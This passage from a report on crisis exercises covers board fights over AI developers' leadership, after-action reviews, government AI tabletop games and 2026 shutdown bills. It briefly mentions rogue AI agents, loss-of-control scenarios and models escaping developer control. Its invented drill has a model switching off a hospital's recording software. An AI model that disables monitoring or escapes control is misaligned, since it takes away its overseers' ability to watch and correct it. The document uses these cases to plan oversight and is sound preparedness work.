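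### Scoring both kinds of error

In the room where the alarm is true, the observer counts the hours between the first report and the first restriction. Under the exercise's invented figures, each day without a restriction causes about $57 million of harm. In the room where the alarm is false, the observer counts the hours between the evaluator's result and the end of the restriction. Each day of that delay costs about $1 million, and a withdrawal adds $80 million.

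The observer should score separately whether each group followed the rule it wrote beforehand. Restricting Alder on Monday is the right decision in both rooms, even though it turns out to be unnecessary in one. A group that ignored the first test and was lucky should not get credit for good judgement. If the groups act differently before Thursday, the evidence cannot be the reason, so the organiser should find out which player or argument caused the difference.

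The organiser can also repeat the game with one new rule that lets the head of safety block unattended work for 48 hours without asking anyone. If Tarn tests 12 safe models a year with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, it should expect 1.2 false alarms a year. These would cost about $2.7 million a year if each led to a 48-hour restriction, and $96 million if each led to a withdrawal. Tarn can therefore afford to let the head of safety impose the restriction alone, but probably not order a withdrawal alone.

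The group that had the false alarm should play one more turn, set a month later. The head of safety receives another worrying result, weaker than the first, and decides privately whether to report it. By then he has been wrong twice, and his colleagues may have spent Thursday evening telling him what they lost because of him. If he decides to wait for better evidence, the observer should ask him what his colleagues said.

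## Reviewing the exercise and changing the rules

If Tarn's head of safety keeps his second warning to himself, an observer can record his silence but will not know the reason for it. The players learn the reason in an after-action review, a structured comparison of what they expected, what happened and why.

### Running an after-action review

The American military developed the after-action review. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts, which a board can follow closely. After Tarn's dismissal game, the facilitator might begin by reading out the succession plan and the expectations the directors wrote down beforehand. The group, including the opposing players, then establishes what happened hour by hour. At this point the chief executive's player can reveal that she called the finance chief 20 minutes before the board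 did. The players then discuss what went well or badly and why. Before leaving, they agree on what to do differently and who will make each change.

The Army allows about two hours to review an exercise with its larger units, which is also reasonable for a board. Before the review, the players should take a few minutes to step out of their roles, because some may have just lied convincingly to colleagues they have to work with the next day.

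People soon disagree about what happened in a four-hour game, so observers should write down times and names during play. The U.S. Army prefers experienced observers to high-ranking ones if it has to choose. For a board exercise, a lawyer who has been through one contested dismissal is probably a more useful observer than a more eminent lawyer who hasn't.

The Army also warns against a critique, in which one person lists everybody's mistakes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) write in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* that people who think an assessment could be used against them become defensive and share less. The chair should therefore promise not to use the review to decide who keeps a board seat.

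### Evidence that reviews and exercises help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies. On average, people and teams who held reviews outperformed those who did not by d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with an average score after a review would beat about 75 percent of the comparison group, instead of 50 percent. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this difference in rank as a 25 percent improvement, but it does not mean that anyone did the task 25 percent better.

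The average falls to 0.54 without three studies that reported unusually large effects. The effect averaged 0.58 in studies with objective measures and 1.07 in those that relied on ratings. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from existing differences between teams that held reviews and teams that didn't. Still, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) found a larger average effect, 0.79, across 61 studies.

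The two analyses differ on who should lead a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a much larger effect with a facilitator, but only two of their samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews worked best when the team led them, and that self-led reviews also did well with objective records such as video. A board could reasonably lead its own discussion if it has the observers' notes and someone other than the chair keeps order.

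The benefit of a review may not last until the next crisis. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, trained 84 students to escape from a simulated burning building. Half reviewed each practice session, and the rest did an unrelated reading task. When the students returned about 12 weeks later, the review group had lost slightly more of their skill but regained it slightly faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Muñoz and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with anaesthetists that found a gain of 3.5 percent after six to nine months.

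Most research on after-action reviews covers soldiers and medical staff, and the most rigorous studies took place in training, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. Soldiers and medical staff often repeat the same task, whereas a director may face only one contested dismissal in a career.

Evidence from real emergencies is more limited. In March 2017, health staff in Manchester rehearsed attacks with many casualties in a tabletop exercise and a live one. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed staff who had responded. Of the 28 who had taken part in the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop. Some had attended both. One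 interviewee had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed decisions on the night.

Skryabina and colleagues call this survey strong objective evidence, which seems too generous because its 86 volunteers assessed themselves. Those who had attended an exercise felt better trained than those who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance about the same. The exercises may have helped both groups, since attendees guided colleagues who had not attended.

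Few other studies follow participants into a real emergency. In *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) found 20 studies of large live exercises, only one of which measured what people did in a later incident. Ten of the 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) each evaluated a single exercise.

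A board should assume that its members will forget much of what they practised. An amended bylaw or contract will still be there in three years, so the board has good reason to spend most of the review deciding what to change.

### What to measure

Players' impressions are a weak guide to what they learned. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* reports a small randomised trial in which trainees thought reviews with a facilitator were more effective, but only the group that guided its own review became significantly faster at critical actions.

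The first decision is the easiest thing to time in a board exercise. The clock starts when the directors receive the inject and stops when they give an instruction that somebody can carry out, so "We need to get ahead of this" does not count. A board can also decide too quickly, as OpenAI's directors probably did, so the observer should also note which available facts the board had not yet asked for when it decided.

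To find out whom the board consulted too late, the observer can compare when the board first spoke to each party on the power map with when it committed to a decision that depended on that party. If Tarn's chair announces the dismissal at 6:40 p.m. and calls the finance chief at 6:55, the call was 15 minutes late, even if he says yes.

Contradictory promises are harder to spot during play because different people make them in different rooms. Observers should write down each promise, who made it and to whom. Afterwards, two people can check every pair. Twelve promises make 66 pairs, which take perhaps half an hour to check. They may discover that the head of research promised her team a new training run, and an hour later the chair promised the investor a freeze on computing spending.

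### Scoring the players' forecasts

Before each turn, players can privately write down how likely they think certain events are. This record is useful because people tend to misremember what they believed before they knew the result. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

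Two of Tarn's directors might make these invented forecasts in the dismissal game.

| Event | Chair | Dissenting director | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance chief agrees on Friday to be interim chief | 90% | 60% | No |
| The main investor publicly backs the board by Saturday night | 70% | 40% | No |
| The chief executive offers to negotiate by Sunday night | 60% | 50% | Yes |
| At least 50 researchers sign the letter by Monday | 20% | 60% | Yes |

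The chair's score is

(0.9² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.8²) / 4 ≈ 0.53,

and the dissenting director's is

(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.4²) / 4 ≈ 0.23.

Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The chair did much worse because she was confident and wrong about the finance chief and the researchers, both of whom her plan depended on.

Players gain nothing by exaggerating. If a director believes that an event has probability q but writes down p, her expected score is

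q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

Four forecasts are far too few to show that one director has better judgement than another. They also measure how well the directors predicted the other players, who may behave differently from the real people. The organiser should leave out forecasts about the board's own decisions, because directors can make those come true, and mark any outcome that the umpire decided. If the umpire decided how many researchers signed, for example, a wrong forecast by the chair may show only that the chair misjudged the umpire. The individual errors are more useful than the total. A director who gave the finance chief a 90 percent chance of accepting, and was wrong, should probably ask the real finance chief whether they would accept.

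### Testing the design on disguised cases

Before using a game as a forecast, a designer should test whether it can reproduce a past control crisis. Kesten Green's disguised role-plays are a model for this kind of test.

The test needs several cases with different endings. If the chief executive returned to power in every case, a game that always produced that result would match them all. In 2014, the board of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, fired its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Staff stopped work, customers stayed away, and that August his relatives agreed to sell him their shares, which returned him to power. In 2017, Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber after large investors demanded it, and he did not return to the job.

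One person should write the briefing using only facts from before the real case ended, and someone who does not know how it ended should list the possible outcomes. The writer can disguise the case by turning the supermarket into a chain of clinics, but has to keep each party's real powers. Warehouse workers can leave a shop's shelves empty within days, so the clinics need staff who can disrupt them just as quickly. After each session, the organiser asks the players whether they recognised the case and discards the run if anyone did.

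Suppose the designer runs five cases ten times each, with four possible outcomes per case, and compares the most common result with the real one. Someone guessing would get at least two of the five right about 37 percent of the time, so two correct results would show almost nothing. The chance of guessing at least four is

5(0.25⁴)(0.75) + 0.25⁵ ≈ 1.6 percent,

so four would be decent evidence that the design works. The ten runs of one case share a briefing and cannot replace more cases. By Green's estimate of 50 hours for ten sessions, the whole test would take about 250 hours of an expert's time. That is a lot for a training game, which does not need to forecast anything, but cheap for a forecast that might persuade a board to fire someone.

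If the real outcome never appears, the designer should look for a missing party or a power that the briefing left out. The designer should then test the revised game on a new case, because anyone can adjust a game until it produces an ending they already know.

### From findings to new rules

These changes answer weaknesses that a control-crisis exercise is likely to expose.

| Change | Weakness it answers | How it can go wrong |
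|---|---|---|
| A written removal procedure covering notice, quorum, evidence and the chief executive's reply | Directors act on unchecked claims or hold an invalid vote | Every extra step gives her time to organise |
| Two or three interim leaders who have agreed to serve | The only candidate refuses | One of them starts campaigning for the job |
| Independent lawyers for the board, chosen in advance | The company's usual lawyers work for the chief executive every day | Directors leave the decision to the lawyers |
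| Draft statements for several kinds of departure | The board cannot explain itself within hours | The board publishes a draft that no longer fits the facts |
| Share terms that do not depend on who is chief executive | Staff lose money if she leaves | Buyers pay less for the shares |
| An agreed order for telling investors and suppliers | A partner learns the news from a reporter | A partner leaks it or tries to stop the dismissal |
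| A rule on who speaks to regulators for the company | Regulators hear two official versions | Staff think they may not report a danger |

The removal procedure should state who can call a meeting when the chair is part of the dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chair, Greg Brockman, did not know about the meeting at which the board fired Sam Altman. The board also accused Altman of not being consistently candid, but gave no details. A draft statement with a blank for one checkable example would have made the directors notice if they could not fill it.

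Foley & Lardner recommends keeping legal, communications and executive search advisers on standby. The board's own lawyers also need copies of the bylaws and main contracts before a crisis, since the directors may not want to ask the chief executive's staff for them during one.

Changing the share terms costs money. If the buyers of Tarn's $300 million of staff shares gave up their right to withdraw in exchange for a 5 percent discount, the staff would receive $15 million less. The staff might prefer that to losing the whole sale, but the company should ask them.

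The rule on regulators should cover only the company's official position and state plainly that staff may still report concerns themselves. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Each change needs someone responsible for making it. The State of Indiana's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan*, a template for emergency agencies, has columns for the corrective action, the responsible organisation, a contact person, and start and completion dates. FEMA's *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview* adds a person or group to track progress. At Tarn, someone other than the chief executive should track changes to the procedure for dismissing her.

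The next review can begin with the recommendations from the previous one. Nigerian health officials reviewed their response to Lassa fever, a viral disease, in successive years. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews* compared the reports and matched some recommendations from one year with improvements in the next.

### When a fix protects the wrong person

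Suppose the exercise leaves Tarn's directors worried that a narrow majority could fire a good chief executive in a panic, so they decide to require four of the five votes for a dismissal. This rule would have stopped the three-to-two dismissal in the game. It would also protect a chief executive who hides failed safety tests, as long as two directors support her.

Since October 2025, OpenAI has required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss its chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

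The new rule might not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023. Only three of the six directors were not employees, so two votes would have met the threshold, and all three wanted him out. Ilya Sutskever's vote, which was essential under the old rule, would not have counted. On today's larger board, the rule gives a minority of outside directors more power to keep a chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation can still replace directors, but that takes longer and is more drastic.

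SpaceX's protection is much stronger. Only the holders of its Class B shares, which Musk controls, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported in May. This overrides the usual rule that a board can dismiss its chief executive. An earlier Fortune (2026) report said companies typically defend extra votes for founders as a way to let them pursue a long-term vision, while critics say the arrangement reduces accountability. CII (2026), which represents institutional investors, objected that buyers of SpaceX's ordinary shares would have "little or no voice".

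A founder with secure control can order an expensive safety shutdown that angry investors would otherwise reverse, but can also ignore a safety team that asks for one. It may be better to protect safety decisions directly than to protect the founder's control. The safety committee at OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release regardless of who is chief executive, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had delayed some releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

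Before adopting a new rule, the board should replay the exercise twice under that rule, once with an innocent chief executive and a hasty board, and once with a chief executive who has hidden a failed test. If the four-vote rule keeps the chief executive in office both times, the directors might instead keep the simple majority and require a 48-hour suspension before the final vote to check the evidence.

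### Signs that an exercise is for show

A board should be suspicious of an exercise that goes smoothly. *Emergency planning and management in health care* warns that exercises tend to rehearse expected events that run to plan, and to cover every issue in the time allotted. The equivalent in a control-crisis exercise is that an investor gives way after one phone call, or staff accept the board's first statement. It is also a bad sign if the chief executive chooses the scenario and edits the report. The organiser should be able to name at least one moment when a player did something the board had not prepared for.

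High ratings from players are weak evidence that an exercise was useful. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in a group of international health exercises gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. If a board enjoyed its exercise but found no gaps, it should check whether anyone was looking for them.

A vague action item such as "improve communication with stakeholders" has no owner or deadline, whereas "the chair will ask the finance chief by March 1 whether he would serve as interim chief" has both. When action items are vague, the same finding may return year after year. In *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a manager recalled that the issue of staff shortages came up after every incident "but was never really addressed". Anyone judging a company's exercises can ask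 for the last two action lists and check whether the same items appear on both.

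## What governments and regulators could run or require

A regulator could ask every frontier AI developer for those action lists, but no government seems to do so yet. Officials have mostly practised their own decisions about AI, in exercises where the developer is a single player whose leaders all agree.

### What officials have rehearsed so far

RAND probably has the most extensive series of exercises, "Day After AGI". Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, industry leaders and academics. In a typical session, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and ten or more players act as the senior officials who advise the US president. Girven, a RAND researcher, says the goal is to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

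In the scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. Smith and colleagues report that the players expected to need help from the companies that make and run the machines. About two thirds of the 50 or so players were analysts, not current or former officials, so the sessions are better evidence of which tools the government lacks than of how real officials would behave.

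Another scenario, which RAND ran six times, begins with news that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company announces that it has reached it and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players had to judge whether such technical claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check them. The company in the scenario makes a single request, though a real company's leaders might disagree about such a claim.

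RAND also ran a biological scenario ten times, with 119 participants. In it, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' top priority was better early warning of outbreaks. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them.

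The European version comes closest to a developer's internal affairs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who act against the company have to admit their own failure. In the second turn, a rival publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, and the ministers lose whatever leverage they had.

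The ministers spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Relying on the developer would be even harder if its board and chief executive gave different accounts.

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation that began with unclear intelligence about a loss of control at a frontier AI developer. The roles named in its report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), are US agencies and foreign states. One participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise that spring, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

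In one RAND scenario, the players are business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026). After watching five of RAND's exercises and interviewing practitioners, Cibralic, Predd and Girven recommended that developers set up formal routes for reporting a risk to more senior people (*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, 2026). This is sensible advice, but a route that ends with the chief executive can fail if the board has just fired that person.

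None of the published accounts of these games mentions a board dismissing a chief executive or two people claiming to run the same developer. Officials who have played them have therefore practised deciding what to ask of a company, but not working out who has the authority to speak for it.

### A real shutdown in June 2026

Governments already improvise their responses to AI incidents. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls later that month.

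Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the government wanted a complete shutdown and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. He also thinks officials hardly considered the effect on allied countries, which lost access too. If he is wrong about the motive, officials shut down far more than they intended. An exercise with one Anthropic engineer would probably have exposed either problem within an hour.

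### How banks, nuclear plants and power companies rehearse

Three other industries have much more experience of rehearsing under a regulator's eye. The table describes the American systems.

| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who designs it? | The bank writes and tests its own plan to the regulators' requirements | The plant's owner writes the scenario, and the regulator reviews it | An industry body writes the scenario, and each company adapts it |
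| Who watches? | The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and FEMA for the response outside the plant | Mostly the companies' own staff |
| What follows a bad result? | A new plan, then limits on growth, and eventually a forced sale of businesses | A repeat exercise, and possibly a shutdown | No penalty |
| What does the public see? | Part of the plan, and the regulators' verdict | Inspection findings and FEMA's reports | General lessons, without company names |

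Since the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, large American banks have had to explain how they could fail without wrecking the financial system. In April 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest domestic banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short that December, so the regulators barred it from setting up new international units or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the ban four months later, once the bank had fixed the plan. European regulators go further and expect banks to rehearse parts of their plans.

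Under the American guidance, the biggest banks should also prepare "governance playbooks" that set out when the board has to act, what conflicts of interest the directors may have and how the bank will keep essential staff. All three would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

A good plan may still go unused. Swiss regulators had spent years preparing a plan for the failure of Credit Suisse, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023, the government instead arranged its sale to a rival, UBS.

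Nuclear plants have the strictest system, which grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each plant holds a major exercise every two years. Staff have 15 minutes to recognise and declare an emergency, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The plant's owner must then assess its own performance, and inspectors check whether it found the important mistakes. If FEMA finds a serious fault in the local authorities' response, they normally have to repeat that part within 120 days. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doubts that a plant's emergency plans can protect the public, and the problems are not fixed within four months, it decides whether to shut the reactor down. These are the rules for large reactors as of 2025, when the Commission began a broad rewrite of its regulations.

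GridEx, the electricity grid exercise, has taken place every two years since 2011. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's compulsory standards, runs it through its information-sharing centre. Hundreds of organisations respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks, and senior executives and officials hold a separate discussion. A poor performance has no consequences for a company, so it can choose difficult simulated events. Many of the companies must still rehearse, because a separate standard requires them to test their cyberattack response plans at least every 15 months.

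### What carries over to a fight for control

At a nuclear plant, the shift manager on duty can declare an emergency without asking the chief executive, so a dispute over who is chief executive would hardly affect that decision. An AI developer could similarly give a named safety officer the authority to restrict a model, and have the board and the chief executive agree in writing that a leadership dispute doesn't suspend that authority.

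In a rehearsed leadership crisis, a regulator can grade whether the company told the authorities within an hour who could restrict its models, whether the engineers obeyed that person, and whether the safety team could still report a problem. It should not grade the board's decision on whether to dismiss the chief executive, because that decision has no right answer, whereas most of the tasks that inspectors grade in a nuclear exercise do.

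Banks are of limited use as a comparison for frontier AI developers. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually takes it over, which settles who is in charge. Nobody has an equivalent power over a frontier AI developer, so a leadership dispute there may continue until one side gives in or a court rules. Regulators can also use a bank's capital and cash to decide when to step in, but they have no similar measure of whether a board has lost control of its company.

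Following GridEx's example, developers could start with a shared, ungraded exercise about a fictional company, which would let them learn without admitting weaknesses to a regulator. However, a voluntary exercise would probably miss the company that needed it most, because the developer with the most divided board has the most reason to stay away.

### Powers and bills in late 2026

No law or bill in the table appears to require a developer to rehearse a crisis, let alone a crisis over its own leadership.

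| Law or bill | Shortest deadline for a report | Who could order a model stopped | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours for an imminent danger to life, otherwise 15 days | No special power | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No special power | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for the most serious disruption of infrastructure | European Commission, backed by fines | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
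| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Secretary of homeland security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, for an outside evaluator | Secretary of commerce | Introduced in the House in July |
| Anthropic's draft | 72 hours, for an outside evaluator | Federal judge | Leaked draft |

California's law comes closest to covering internal disputes. It requires large developers to publish how they govern themselves and respond to safety incidents, and it protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. During a leadership split, a safety researcher could therefore go to the state without first deciding which leader to tell. New York's law is similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that published safety frameworks and risk assessments recur in American and foreign laws, so a developer can satisfy much of this legislation by producing documents.

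The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that sign must say who is responsible for serious risks at each level, including the board, and must regularly test their security by having people attack it. The code does not require them to rehearse disagreements among the people responsible.

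Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can investigate the charity's directors and take them to court if they neglect its mission. In 2025 the attorneys general secured the commitments that give OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt a release. OpenAI would probably hold an exercise if they asked for one. No charity controls Anthropic, so they have no comparable power over it.

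The White House has set up a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency checks models' hacking abilities before release, as Bullock describes in a commentary for *Lawfare*. The programme does not test the companies themselves.

### The off-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. It covers companies that sell access to models developed with over $100 million of computing, if they earned at least $500 million from those models in the previous year.

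After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to save the model's weights, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless a court intervened.

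Those seven days are longer than the whole OpenAI crisis lasted. An order issued on the day of a dismissal could therefore affect which side wins, because one side would have to explain to staff and investors why the company's main product was off.

The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, or roughly 11 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $183 million a day. A chief executive fighting for her job might decide to defy the order and pay the fine.

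The bill counts interference with "a lawful instruction to shut down" a model as a serious incident, and it does not limit this to interference by the model itself. If an interim chief executive orders a shutdown during a control crisis and the dismissed one tells engineers to ignore it, the secretary would have to know whose instruction was lawful, but the bill doesn't say how to decide.

The bill could also miss the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

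Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so he can also promote it when they take control of the House in January. Curi reports that the idea has some support in the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. An off switch is still worth having if it works on one company's models, but the bill would not require anyone to practise using it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires an annual test, with results reported to the board.

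### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a broader law, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, which have to cover incident response and internal governance. The official could plausibly use those standards to require a drill, so Congress may not need to write that requirement into the law.

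The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator, who would have 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, and executives would probably worry more about prosecution than about the fines.

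If both bills passed unchanged, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the off-switch bill would give a similar power to another department. In a crisis, each of a developer's two factions might call the department it thought more likely to take its side.

The FRONTIER Act could affect whether states can require drills. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. In November, Trahan's office published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws, but according to Broadband Breakfast, no new bill text has followed.

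Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model.

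*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic promised changes after other safety advocates also objected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). One advantage of leaving the decision to a judge is that, in a control crisis, a judge is less likely than a political appointee to favour one faction. But judges would need to act within hours, and most have never handled such a case, so they should take part in any exercise about this draft.

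### Objections to regulators' involvement

A regulator that gets involved in a board dispute may help decide the outcome. Even taking a phone call can have this effect if the caller then tells staff that the government recognises her as chief executive. One faction may also exaggerate a danger in its report to the regulator, hoping for an order that embarrasses the other.

The worry is greater when the government is in a dispute with the company, as with the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic. Anthropic won a preliminary victory in court in March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, before the August ruling against the label. A developer in such a dispute would have good reason not to show the government how its board might split.

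To stay neutral in a leadership dispute, a regulator could follow the example of Delaware's business court. When two groups claim to run a company, the court often issues a "status quo order", which lets the people in charge handle daily business but limits major changes until the court rules. A regulator could similarly insist that both sides keep the safety team in place, preserve records and obey lawful safety orders, without saying who should win. This would not be perfectly neutral, because keeping things as they are usually helps whoever is in office at the time.

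Leaks are another serious problem. A plan that names possible successors to a listed company's chief executive could move its share price, and officials who had seen it might be tempted to trade. Federal law lets a bank give its regulators legally privileged documents without waiving the privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no such protection. Congress could extend it to them, but until it does, developers should keep succession plans and legal advice out of a regulator's exercise. The regulator needs to know whether a plan works, which it can find out without learning the successors' names.

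Compulsory exercises can also stop testing real readiness, especially if a bad result leads to a fine, because companies would then lobby for easy scenarios and rehearse the answers. The nuclear rules are meant to prevent this by requiring scenarios that staff cannot anticipate. It would also help to penalise developers for skipping an exercise or leaving a fault uncorrected, but not for making mistakes during the exercise.

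A developer could still advertise a good result as proof that its models are safe. The regulator should therefore publish which tasks the developer completed and which corrections are overdue, rather than a single grade.

### The first 72 hours after a split

California's Office of Emergency Services could host a first exercise, because it already receives developers' incident reports. This sketch reuses Tarn AI, and all its details are invented. Tarn earns about $1.1 billion a year from Alder, the model in the shutdown exercise, which puts it well above the $500 million revenue threshold for California's stricter duties.

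On Friday at 6 p.m., Tarn's board votes three to two to dismiss the chief executive. She says the vote was invalid because the two dissenting directors had too little notice, and she refuses to leave. The finance chief has agreed to be interim chief executive. Nobody in the exercise, including the umpire, knows who is legally right, because a court would need weeks to decide.

About 25 people play for one day. Two teams represent Tarn's rival leaders, and other players represent its safety officer, its engineers, its cloud supplier and a hospital that uses Alder. The remaining players are officials from the state emergency office, the attorney general's office and the federal government, plus a retired judge. Former executives can play Tarn's leaders, so no real company has to reveal its plans.

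| Hours | Inject | What officials must decide | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Both leaders write to say that they alone speak for Tarn. | Whom to contact about safety | Whether any official calls either of them the chief executive |
| 6 to 18 | An engineer reports that Alder is switching off the hospital's recording software. | Whether the 24-hour deadline applies, and who at Tarn must report | When a usable report arrives, and from whom |
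| 18 to 30 | The interim chief orders a restriction, and the chief executive tells engineers to ignore it. | Whether any agency can order it, and under which law | How long the engineers take to restrict a test copy of Alder |
| 30 to 42 | The hospital says that a sudden restriction would delay urgent messages from patients. | Whether to allow time for a backup | Who calls the hospital, and when |
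| 42 to 54 | A reporter obtains a draft of the state's statement. | What to confirm | How many people had the draft |
| 54 to 66 | The judge temporarily returns the chief executive to office. | Whether to change any instruction | Whether the restriction survives the change of leader |
| 66 to 72 | The engineer's evidence turns out to be either sound or exaggerated. | Whether to keep the restriction | Whether officials had checked the evidence themselves |

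The organiser tosses a coin beforehand to choose the ending. If the evidence was exaggerated, the players also learn that the interim chief's allies encouraged the engineer to report it, and officials have to explain why their actions helped one side.

The third turn should include a technical test in which engineers from a participating developer restrict an actual model that no customer is using. The test would show how long this takes, which people in a meeting can easily underestimate. The umpire should also let the officials discover that they have no clear power to order the restriction. Under the laws in force in December 2026, they would mostly have to ask the developer for it, unless a federal agency improvised as the Commerce Department did in June.

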